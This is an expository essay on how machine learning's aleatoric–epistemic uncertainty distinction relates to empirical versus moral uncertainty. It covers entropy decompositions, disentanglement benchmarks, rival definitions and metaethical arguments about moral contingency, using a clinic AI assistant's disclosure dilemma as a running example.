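# How aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning relate to empirical and moral uncertainty

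## The two distinctions and the question of how they relate

Machine-learning researchers usually sort the uncertainty of a prediction into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Moral philosophers instead distinguish empirical uncertainty, about what is, was or will be the case, from moral uncertainty, about what is right or valuable. Moral uncertainty could remain even for someone who knew all the relevant non-moral facts. The two distinctions come from separate literatures and serve different purposes, but software that advises people can face all four kinds of uncertainty in a single request, and it is not obvious how the distinctions relate.

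### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

If a coin is known to be fair, the best forecast for the next toss is 50% heads, and no extra context or training data will improve it, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes in its own version of the example. Now suppose that a workshop makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and that someone hands over a coin without saying which kind it is. The forecast for the first toss is again 50%, but this time because the coin's bias is unknown. Ten tosses will nearly always reveal the bias and move the forecast to about 90% or about 10%. More tosses can't remove the remaining one-in-ten chance of a surprise. The workshop coin therefore carries both epistemic uncertainty about its bias and aleatoric uncertainty about each toss. *Uncertainty Quantification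 as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction with a single coin, where more tosses give a more precise estimate of the bias but leave the next toss as unpredictable as that bias makes it.

Two quantities from information theory measure this. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a probability distribution is. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that always lands the same way has none, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a little under half a bit. Mutual information measures how much we should expect the entropy of one unknown to fall when we learn another. The first toss of the workshop coin has one bit of entropy. Learning the kind of coin would reduce that to a little under half a bit, so the mutual information between the toss and the kind of coin is slightly more than half a bit. Machine-learning researchers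 commonly treat the mutual information as the epistemic share of the uncertainty and the remaining entropy as the aleatoric share.

A probability alone does not show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning*, give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be exactly as unsure about that as about a coin toss, but can find the answer in a dictionary. They also borrow a contrast from weather forecasting, where a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from very little data.

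*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Machine learning took the terms from statistics and risk analysis. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Sorting uncertainties this way shows an engineer where further work could reduce them. It also helps prevent the mistake of treating random events as independent when they depend on the same unknown quantity. To someone who does not know the workshop coin's bias, every head makes the next head more likely, so a safety calculation that treated the tosses as independent would be wrong. The National Academies'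 *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes handling the two kinds separately as fundamental to a method for estimating earthquake hazard. Structural engineers still use the distinction, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) do in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) finds the terms in machine learning papers from 2012 and 2014 and dates their popularity to work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017. Researchers use the distinction mainly to decide which data to collect. Labels cost money, and a label teaches a model little if the outcome is essentially random. In active learning, where the system helps choose its next training examples, researchers therefore send inputs with high epistemic uncertainty for labelling. They also use the distinction to flag unfamiliar inputs,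 on which a model may be confidently wrong. Kendall and Gal wrote in 2017 that epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty does not. Bickford Smith and colleagues count this among the misleading claims in the literature, because a model's uncertainty is not guaranteed to behave this way far from its training data.

Researchers also use the measures to detect errors. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked both kinds of uncertainty at each word-piece as five fairly small language models worked through arithmetic and logic problems. They used the shapes of the resulting curves to predict whether the final answer would be right. Their best score was 0.807, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but some models' curves predicted little better than chance on the logic problems.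 The aleatoric measures, used individually, did slightly better than the epistemic one.

Whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic always depends on the model and the available data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so what had been aleatoric uncertainty would turn out to be ignorance of physics. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two groups of data points overlap when a model has only one measurement of each point, so the group to which some points belong seems random. Adding a second measurement separates the groups cleanly.

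### Empirical and moral uncertainty

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces its subject with two cases. In the first, Alice has £20, which she can spend on a pleasant meal out or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every morally relevant empirical fact about what the money would do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In the second, a government is deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know how much the tax would cost people alive now and how it would benefit people in the future, but they do not know how to weigh the two groups' interests against each other.

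Moral uncertainty is the doubt about what to do that would remain if someone knew all the non-moral facts bearing on a choice. By this test, *uncertainty and utilitarianism* classes whether shrimps can feel pain as an empirical question. It classes whether a minor human gain justifies killing an animal as a moral one, because a person who knew all about animal minds could still be unsure of the answer.

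A person can be uncertain about what they ought to do without being morally uncertain. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells the case. Drug A will very likely relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She has no doubt about what matters, so her uncertainty is entirely empirical. The sensible choice is drug A, even though one of the other two would certainly do better. MacAskill and colleagues use a version in which the doctor cannot get any further evidence. Uncertainty can therefore be empirical even when the person who has it cannot reduce it.

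"Normative" is a broader term than "moral". MacAskill and colleagues use "normative uncertainty" to cover doubts about which theories of rational choice and knowledge are correct, as well as doubts about morality. The EA Forum's *Normative uncertainty* adds prudential uncertainty, which is doubt about what is good for oneself, and warns that authors use these labels inconsistently. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) deliberately uses the broader term because moral constraints are only some of the norms an AI system has to respect. A system that is unsure how much evidence it needs before asserting something faces a normative question, but not necessarily a moral one.

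### A request at a clinic

A patient's daughter asks a clinic's AI assistant for her father's diagnosis. He is gravely ill and about to start a treatment. Three unknowns affect how the assistant should reply.

One uncertainty is whether the treatment will work for the patient. Suppose it works for about half of patients like him, and no available test can predict whether he is one of them. His recovery is then a matter of chance, as far as anyone can model it.

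Another is whether he signed a form allowing the clinic to share his condition with his family. He either did or didn't, and checking the right record could settle it.

The last question is whether his family's need to prepare for what may be coming outweighs his confidentiality. If he had signed a form, this question would not need an answer, since he would have given his permission. But suppose that the search finds no form and he is too ill to be consulted. Staff may ask what he would have wanted, which is another question of fact and perhaps an answerable one. A privacy law or clinic rule may determine what the assistant is allowed to disclose, but neither its existence nor any clinic record shows that it strikes the right balance between a patient's privacy and a family's need.

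The philosophers' test classes the questions about the treatment and the form as empirical, and the question of how to balance family against confidentiality as moral. The machine learning distinction classes uncertainty about the treatment as aleatoric and uncertainty about the form as epistemic, but it has no evident place for the moral question. Probabilities would not separate the three questions either, because if the assistant assigned 50% to each, each would have an entropy of one bit.

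The doubt about confidentiality could be aleatoric, like the doubt about the treatment, epistemic, like the doubt about the form, or neither, and there is a case for each. It looks aleatoric because more patient records will not settle it, and thoughtful people who share all the facts still give different answers. But if there is a right answer, the assistant and its designers simply don't know it, which would make the doubt epistemic. A third category also has a precedent. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds an "ontological" uncertainty to the usual pair, about whether the analyst has chosen adequate variables, categories and models. That proposal is about statistical practice and not morality in particular, but it shows that some people who work with the aleatoric–epistemic pair have found it incomplete for reasons of their own.

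### What a mapping has to do

An account that connects the two pairs should first put each case in one category. Ordinary machine learning does not always do this. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, discusses the error that remains when a model is of the wrong type for its data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. One school calls this error aleatoric because infinite data will not remove it, while another says it is not aleatoric because a better type of model would. Cases involving confidentiality will be even harder to classify consistently unless the account also specifies the target, meaning the quantity that the model has to predict. For the daughter's request, the target could be what most of the clinic's nurses would say, which a survey could reveal, or whether telling her would in fact be right.

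The account should also specify for the system what would reduce the uncertainty, and "more data" is too vague. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. At one site, every label is a fair coin flip. At a second site, every label equals the same hidden bit. All the training data come from the first site, and the task is to predict a label at the second. A million labels from the first site leave the prediction at one bit of entropy, while a single label from the second removes the uncertainty completely. This uncertainty is wholly epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is epistemic by the standard definition, which counts only the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to some way of getting data.

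At the clinic, more data on treatment outcomes would not settle the question of the consent form, but a single lookup would. Likewise, uncertainty about confidentiality is not necessarily aleatoric just because more medical records cannot settle it, since something else might reduce it. MacAskill and colleagues, for instance, treat ethical reflection and study as ways to gain moral information, whose value one can estimate. Anyone who classifies moral uncertainty as epistemic has to name the inquiry that would reduce it, and anyone who classifies it as aleatoric has to maintain that no inquiry would.

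Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of an agent's uncertainty may be irrelevant if it must decide at once, because the decision depends only on the probabilities. The source matters when the agent can decline to answer, wait, or look for more information. There is nothing to look up about the treatment, so it is sensible to plan around even odds. For the form, it is sensible to search before replying. Possible responses to the uncertainty about balancing family and confidentiality include handing the request to a member of staff and weighing the options by expected choiceworthiness, which averages each option's value over rival moral standards according to one's confidence in them. Waiting has a downside here because it leaves the daughter unprepared, but a disclosure can't be undone.

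## How machine learning divides the uncertainty of a prediction

A system that treats noise and ignorance differently needs an estimate of how much of its uncertainty comes from each. A single forecast does not separate the two, so researchers compare several models that all fit the training data. The uncertainty counts as aleatoric if the models all assign an outcome a probability of about 50%, and as epistemic if each model assigns a high probability to a different outcome.

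### The entropy decomposition

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, gave this comparison its standard form. They worked with Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network settles on a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while a Bayesian one keeps a probability distribution over them. Write x for the input, y for the unknown outcome and w for the weights. Then

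H(y | x) = E_w[ H(y | x, w) ] + I(y; w | x)

or, in words, total uncertainty equals aleatoric uncertainty plus epistemic uncertainty.

The left-hand side is the entropy of the average prediction across all the plausible models. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions. Each model has fixed weights, so any entropy in its prediction is noise under that model. The second term, the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, is zero only when all the models make the same prediction. In practice, researchers usually replace the full distribution over weights with an ensemble, a handful of models trained for the same task, and count each model equally.

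Here are the results for three ensembles of two models, each asked for the probability that the answer to some question is yes.

| The two forecasts | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

In every row the average forecast is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Both models in the first pair forecast a fair coin, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second pair, each model's forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from the models' disagreement. These numbers are the same as for the workshop coin because the two models correspond to its two possible biases.

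In the third row, the models disagree about which answer is more likely, but the epistemic term is almost zero because each forecast is close to even. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace criticism of this weakness to work by Wimmer and colleagues in 2023. The first row has a similar problem, since two models that have learned nothing might both output 0.5, and the formula would attribute their ignorance to noise.

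The epistemic term is useful for choosing data because mutual information is symmetric. It measures how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about a label, which is also how much knowing the label would reduce uncertainty about the weights. The input with the highest epistemic term is therefore the one whose label should be most informative about the weights. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three toy problems with irregular noise. Over 150 rounds, one version of their model requested labels where the epistemic term was highest, and another requested them where total entropy was highest. The first version predicted new data better on two of the problems. Its advantage was largest on a simulated physical system, where it scored 1.18 against 0.57 on a scale that rewards giving high probability to what happens. On the third problem, the two quantities rose and fell together,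 and the two versions performed about equally well.

The same paper also gives a version of the formula that uses variance instead of entropy. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their average predictions. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the models that forecast 0.9 and 0.1 have a total variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. The epistemic share is 64% by variance, compared with 53% by entropy.

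### Choices that move the split

The share of uncertainty that is epistemic depends heavily on the target, even when the coin and the forecaster's knowledge stay the same. Someone who does not know the workshop coin's bias has one bit of uncertainty about the next toss, of which 0.53 is epistemic. If the target is whether heads or tails will come up more often in the next three tosses, the uncertainty is still one bit, but 0.82 of it is epistemic, because a coin with a 90% chance of heads produces a majority of heads 97% of the time. If the target is which kind of coin it is, the whole bit is epistemic.

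The division also depends on which inputs the model uses. In the example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two groups of points overlapped on one measurement but were separate once a second was added. They also note that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Adding measurements therefore tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty itself has two parts. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about which model of a given type is best, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the type is right, and an ensemble can miss it entirely. If an analyst fits an ensemble of straight lines to a curve, the lines converge with enough data, so their disagreement disappears and the decomposition attributes the remaining error to noise. *Position* warns that an analyst who has labelled the error aleatoric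 may never try a better type of model.

Young's example of two sites, where labels from one gave no information about the other, shows that the split also depends on which data a system can collect. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the split "a modeling convention", not a property of the data. Once an engineer has specified the target, the inputs, the type of model and the available data, there is still a fact about how much of the uncertainty more data would remove.

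### Rival definitions

Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is even when all of those choices are fixed. *Position* describes a learner that must estimate the probability of an outcome and has ruled out every value except 0 and 1, as if a coin had either two heads or two tails. Measured by mutual information, the learner's epistemic uncertainty is one bit, the maximum, because the two remaining values predict opposite outcomes with certainty. By the axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed, it should be close to zero, because only two values remain. On their view, epistemic uncertainty is greatest when the learner finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits in that case.

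Each answer suits a different purpose. The first learner would learn everything from a single toss, whereas the second would need many tosses to estimate the bias precisely and would learn little from any one of them. Mutual information measures how much a learner would gain from the next toss, which is what someone paying for labels wants to know. The number of surviving models is a better guide to how much the learner has already ruled out.

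*Position* sorts the literature into seven schools. The table adds what each school would imply about the coin that has either two heads or two tails.

| School | Main principle | The coin with two heads or two tails |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, by number of models | How many models the learner believes fit the data | Close to zero |
| Epistemic, by disagreement | How much the possible models disagree about the outcome | Maximal |
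| Epistemic, by density | How far the input lies from the training examples | Depends on the training data |
| Epistemic, as a remainder | Total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty | One bit, if entropy is the measure |
| Aleatoric, within a type of model | The error that the best model of that type would make even with infinite data | Zero |
| Aleatoric, in the data | The variance of the outcome for a given input, leaving out errors due to an overly simple model | Zero |
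| Both, as practitioners' labels | A way to tell others which uncertainties one means to reduce | Epistemic, if someone means to toss the coin |

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR Blogposts version of the same argument, adds two schools of thought that put less weight on the aleatoric-epistemic distinction. One sorts uncertainties by their causes, and the post cites a list of eleven causes in language processing alone. The other builds a separate measure for each practical task.

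Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are even harder to tell apart in conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not say in which country. No amount of training would let the chatbot work out a single date from those words, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the person means, and the reply would settle the date, so the uncertainty also looks epistemic. *Position* presents a case for both readings. In the aleatoric reading, each stage of the conversation is a new input with its own irreducible uncertainty, and the question only moves the chatbot from one input to another. In the epistemic reading, the uncertainty was reducible all along because the chatbot could have asked.

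Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen met the same puzzle in engineering. They suggested that an uncertainty is epistemic until the inquirer stops asking questions, then aleatoric unless the inquirer later thinks of a new one. An uncertainty that looked epistemic can also be relabeled aleatoric if it remains after every attempt to look up the answer. *Position* treats this as a reason to stop sorting a chatbot's uncertainties into two kinds. A milder possible conclusion is that the label changes because the available actions change, so a designer who says whether the chatbot may ask questions, and of whom, can still say which uncertainties are reducible.

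### Whether the two estimates separate in practice

Even someone who accepts the entropy decomposition needs to check that its two terms measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen methods of estimating uncertainty and tested them on two standard datasets of labelled images, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They tuned each method and ran its best version with five random seeds. For each of the twelve methods that produce the spread of predictions the decomposition needs, they ranked the test images by the aleatoric estimate and by the epistemic estimate. They then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

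On ImageNet the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 eleven of the twelve methods reached at least 0.93. *Position*, which relies heavily on this result, gives the range as 0.8 to 0.999. Either way, an image that ranked high on one measure nearly always ranked high on the other.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are scarce in ImageNet, so models have had less chance to learn about them. To see how much this explains, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also paired a method that measures how far an image lies from the training data with one that takes the entropy of an ordinary network's forecast, and found a correlation of only 0.15. They conclude that the problem lies in the formulas rather than the images. However,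 they tuned the distance method on the same kind of corrupted image they used to test it, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, dispute the use of correlation as a test. They prove that if the two true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, good estimates of them must be correlated as well. Their own test changes one kind of uncertainty while holding the other steady. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained models on anything from 1% to 100% of the data. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled anything from none to all of the labels. The epistemic term of the entropy decomposition behaved fairly well, falling as data increased and changing little as labels became noisier. The aleatoric term usually rose with more data, although the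 data were no noisier than before. An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet showed the same pattern, with a sound epistemic estimate and a contaminated aleatoric one.

The proof shows that a high correlation need not indicate a problem, but it does not explain correlations above 0.78 if the images account for only 0.45. That 0.45 may be too low, since errors in the human labels or in the models' estimates would lower it. Both teams still found that the aleatoric term does not measure noise alone.

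Neither team could observe the true uncertainties directly. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, could calculate them because they took real inputs for 13 datasets and generated the outcomes from random processes of their own. They therefore knew which input–output relationships remained plausible after any given sample. They define epistemic uncertainty as having two parts, the spread of those plausible relationships and the distance between their average and the model's prediction. Most of the 17 methods they tested tracked the spread but missed the distance. Models that all err in the same direction, like the straight lines fitted to a curve, disagree little with one another, so their estimated epistemic uncertainty is low.

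The size of the ensemble also limits the epistemic term. With M equally weighted models, this term can never exceed log₂ M bits, because it cannot exceed the uncertainty about which model is right. Two models that classify images into a thousand categories could have a total uncertainty of almost ten bits, but at most one of those bits could count as epistemic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) connects such limits with epistemic collapse, in which the estimate shrinks although the model still lacks training data. Earlier work cited in that paper found that this happened as models grew larger. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that total uncertainty then increasingly follows the aleatoric term. Much of the uncertainty due to a large model's lack of training data could therefore be mistaken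 for noise, and anyone relying on the split would see no reason to collect more.

### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes these difficulties to using two terms for too many quantities. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for four quantities that generally differ: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of the models' forecasts, and the uncertainty that a model would still have after infinite data.

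Its replacement starts with someone who has to choose an action without knowing some fact. A loss function, given in advance, specifies how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss, and that expected loss is the measure of uncertainty. Variance and entropy are special cases. If the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is to name the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the best action is to state one's actual beliefs, and the expected loss is the entropy. The entropy and variance versions gave different epistemic shares for the same two models because they correspond to different losses.

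Jackson's physician Jill is an example. Suppose that a cure has a loss of 0, relief without a cure a loss of 2, and death a loss of 1,000. Drug A has an expected loss of about 2, and B and C each have an expected loss of 500, so Jill chooses A and her uncertainty is about 2. Now suppose that the wrong one of B and C would do nothing, with a loss of 3, instead of killing the patient. B and C would then each have an expected loss of 1.5, so she would choose one of them and her uncertainty would be 1.5. Her uncertainty about which drug is the cure has an entropy of one bit in both versions.

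The same approach divides uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts:

reducible uncertainty = expected loss now − expected loss after unlimited further data

Calculating this requires the loss function, the learner's method of updating on data, and its policy for collecting data. If a laboratory can tell drug B from drug C, testing would reduce Jill's expected loss from 2 to 0, so all her uncertainty is reducible. If no test exists, none of it is reducible, even though the drugs are the same in both cases.

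On this account, the terms of the entropy decomposition are only estimates. The average entropy of the models' forecasts estimates how much entropy would remain after infinite data. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested such estimates on models simple enough for the long-run answer to be known exactly, and found large errors when there was little data. In experiments on choosing training data, the epistemic term selected better data than total entropy did, even where total entropy was the better estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove. They suggest that the epistemic term works because it approximates how much can be learned about the model's parameters from the next observation, which is what matters when labels are acquired a few at a time.

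The framework takes preferences as given. At the clinic, the assistant would need a number for how bad it is to break a patient's confidence and another for how bad it is to leave his family unprepared. The moral question is largely about how those two numbers compare. If a designer sets them before the calculation starts, the expected loss will reflect doubts about the treatment, the form and other facts, but not the moral uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to know what the loss function should be. One of the options they list, a random loss function, would at least allow for uncertainty about it.

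### Critics and defenders of the pair

*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the aleatoric and epistemic categories imply a goal of learning, and a way of measuring epistemic uncertainty, that do not match how machine learning works. It proposes judging forecasts as if they were betting prices. A forecaster is internally coherent if nobody can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets at those prices that the forecaster loses whatever happens. External coherence requires that a Sceptic, an imagined opponent with limited information, cannot exploit the prices.

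Suppose a forecaster gives 50% for every toss of every workshop coin. A Sceptic who sees each coin tossed only once can't profit from this, but one who remembers the previous toss of the same coin can bet on a repeat and will win 82% of the time. The reliability of the forecasts therefore depends on who is betting against them, as well as on the type of model and the data that occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise treats all probabilities as constructed and dependent on a model, and rejects the idea that one kind belongs to chance and another to belief. It considers probabilities useful when they match what happens across chosen sets of cases.

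These arguments count against the view that uncertainties fall into two kinds in nature, but they count less against the engineer's reason for wanting the distinction. If a better-informed Sceptic can beat a forecaster, the forecaster lacks information it might be able to get, and engineers mean much the same when they call an uncertainty reducible.

*Position* itself concedes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty remains useful in structured tasks, such as classifying images, where the form of the inputs and outputs is fixed, and in training, especially for deciding which examples to label. It asks only that researchers say which definition they are using and what they want the estimate for. The purpose matters because similar-sounding tasks can favour different methods. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, some methods were unusually good at predicting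 which of their own answers were wrong. They no longer did better than the others when the task was to decline the most doubtful cases and answer the rest accurately, because they made more mistakes overall.

de Jong and colleagues give an example of the distinction at its most useful. An image classifier may be unsure because it has never met the object in a clear photograph, in which case a person or a better model may recognise it. It may instead be unsure because something is blocking the view, and then asking a person to look at the same photograph will not help, but taking another one will. The two remedies are easy to tell apart here because everyone agrees on what a correct label would be and on how a person or a new photograph could supply it.

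## Whether the two distinctions line up

The two distinctions do not match one to one, because empirical uncertainty can be epistemic, like the doubt about the consent form, or aleatoric, like the doubt about the treatment. The consent form example rules out equating empirical uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty and moral uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty, which someone might propose because the world is full of chance but chance does not decide what is right. Someone might instead propose the opposite pairing, on the grounds that people can look up facts but never stop disagreeing about morality, but the treatment example rules that out.

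Empirical uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic, so the two distinctions are not the same. Philosophers sort uncertainties by subject matter, while machine-learning researchers sort them by their source and what could reduce them. LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) also treats the pairs as separate. It mentions aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only as an analogy, because risk analysts often handle the two differently.

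Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, three of which the clinic can illustrate.

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Whether the treatment will work for this patient | Whether he signed the consent form |
| Moral | No clear example | How to weigh his confidentiality against his family's need, if that question has a right answer |

The two distinctions can cut across each other even if one of the four combinations has no instances. Whether any moral uncertainty is aleatoric matters in practice, because a system that classified a moral question as aleatoric would treat further inquiry as pointless.

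### Whether moral uncertainty can be aleatoric

Chance can affect what someone ought to do. Suppose a nurse promises to phone the daughter tonight if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, whether the nurse will have to phone is as uncertain as the toss. But this isn't moral uncertainty, because someone who knew all the non-moral facts, including how the coin will land, would have no doubt about whether the nurse will have to phone.

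Väyrynen (2021), in *Against Moral Contingentism*, separates moral principles that depend on such facts from "pure" ones that do not. Kicking dogs for fun is wrong, but it would not have been if dogs had shells like armadillos and did not mind. A pure principle, such as the utilitarian one that people ought to bring about the greatest total happiness, is supposed to hold whatever dogs are like. Any moral uncertainty that is aleatoric would have to concern principles of this sort, and there is a short argument that none does:

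1. A pure moral principle is either necessarily true or necessarily false.
2. Whatever is necessarily true has a chance of 1, and whatever is necessarily false has a chance of 0.
3. So no chance process decides whether a pure moral principle is true.

The necessity in question is metaphysical, meaning that a truth could not have been false under any circumstances. Such a truth need not be obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example that gold atoms contain 79 protons. Scientists had to discover this, but nothing made of atoms with a different number of protons could have been gold. Bhogal's *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism* describes the mainstream position as holding that moral principles are metaphysically necessary and the laws of nature are not. On that view, utilitarianism is necessarily true if it is true at all, but the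 world could have followed Newton's physics.

Some philosophers, the moral contingentists, think that moral principles are more like laws of nature. Kit Fine suggested in 2002 that the natural facts fix the ethical ones by a weaker "normative necessity". Gideon Rosen's *What is normative necessity?* (2020) defends a definition on which a claim is normatively necessary if it would have been true however the non-normative facts had turned out. Rosen's argument combines non-naturalism, the view that moral facts are not a kind of natural fact, with Fine's theory that metaphysically necessary truths are those that follow from the natures of things. Roughly, if nothing in the nature of pain or of badness ties one to the other, then pain could have failed to be bad. Väyrynen illustrates the result with two possible worlds that match in every non-moral respect. In one, it is wrong to throw a person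 in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five others, and in the other it is right.

Many philosophers find this variation too arbitrary to accept. Henry Sidgwick, quoted in the encyclopedia, wrote that people must accept an accidental element in physical facts but cannot admit unexplained variation in right and wrong. Väyrynen imagines a counterpart called Wayne, who lives in the utilitarian world and whose life matches Väyrynen's own in every non-moral detail. If different principles have authority over the two of them, something ought to explain why, but a contingentist can point only to a "modal lottery" that put them in different worlds. Anandi Hattiangadi had argued that nobody worries about the same brute difference between worlds with different laws of nature, and Väyrynen replies that people don't have to decide which laws of nature to follow.

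The dispute is still open. Cannon (2025) surveys three versions of moral contingentism in *Moral Contingentism* and considers it a live position. *Moral Contingency and Moral Supervenience* (2025) describes it as increasingly popular. Bhogal finds it incredibly obvious that the Rwandan genocide was wrong, but not at all obvious that it was *necessarily* wrong.

Even if moral principles could have been different, as contingentism holds, no physical chance process decides them. Väyrynen uses the lottery only as a metaphor. By Rosen's definition, a normatively necessary principle would have held however the non-normative facts had turned out. How a coin lands and when an atom decays are non-normative facts, so such a principle would have held whatever the outcome.

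Relativists and conventionalists would object that basic norms do depend on facts about people. If a society's customs make acts right or wrong there, an accident of history could have changed what is right. But uncertainty about what those customs are, or will be, is empirical. The remaining uncertainty is about whether customs make acts right or wrong, and it is hard to see what accident could have decided that.

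The cell would have a genuine example if moral principles involved chance, as the laws of radioactive decay do. Two atoms can be exactly alike, yet one decays today and the other tomorrow. Similarly, a chancy moral principle would allow two embezzlements to be alike in the sum stolen, the trust betrayed and every consequence, yet one would be wrong and the other right by chance. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this. They hold that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, a thesis called supervenience. The encyclopedia quotes Rosen as calling it the least controversial thesis in metaethics. A contingentist can accept supervenience for acts in the same world, because Väyrynen's two trolley cases belong to different worlds.

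The link between necessity and chance also has critics. In *Impossible Odds*, Salmón (2019) argues that something impossible can have a positive chance, though he concedes that philosophers of probability almost universally accept the link. He imagines an American roulette wheel with tape over its 38 numbers, 11 of which are prime. The ball lands on a covered number, and the chance that this number is prime seems to be 11 in 38. Suppose the number is 26. Since 26 could not have been prime, Salmón concludes that something impossible had a positive chance. A defender of the link can reply that 11 in 38 is the chance that the ball lands on some prime, and that 26 itself never had any chance of being prime.

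Even if Salmón is right, the example does not make the truth of moral principles a matter of chance. Suppose the tape covers 38 moral principles, 11 of them true. Before anyone lifts it, the chance that the ball has landed on a true principle is 11 in 38. That uncertainty is aleatoric, but it is about which principle the wheel has picked. Once someone lifts the tape and reads, for example, that a doctor may never break a confidence, any remaining doubt about whether that principle is true does not come from the wheel. The same applies to a system that answers a random sample of moral questions, because chance decides which questions come up but does not affect their correct answers.

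In *Chance and Necessity*, Nolan (2016) responds differently to similar puzzles. Suppose there are 1,000 atoms of nitrogen-17, each with about an even chance of decaying in the next five seconds, and we name whichever one will decay first "Charlie". Suppose also that Charlie is atom 17. It is almost certain that Charlie will decay within five seconds, but only about 50% likely that atom 17 will, although they are the same atom. Nolan argues that only the claim about atom 17 has an objective chance. The claim about Charlie has none, which is different from having a chance of 0. To work out which claims have chances, Nolan would start with the events to which physics assigns them and extend the list from there. Extending it from radioactive decay to claims about the weight of confidentiality seems hard, so on this approach pure moral principles probably have no chances either. That would undermine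 the second step of the argument, but the argument's conclusion would still stand.

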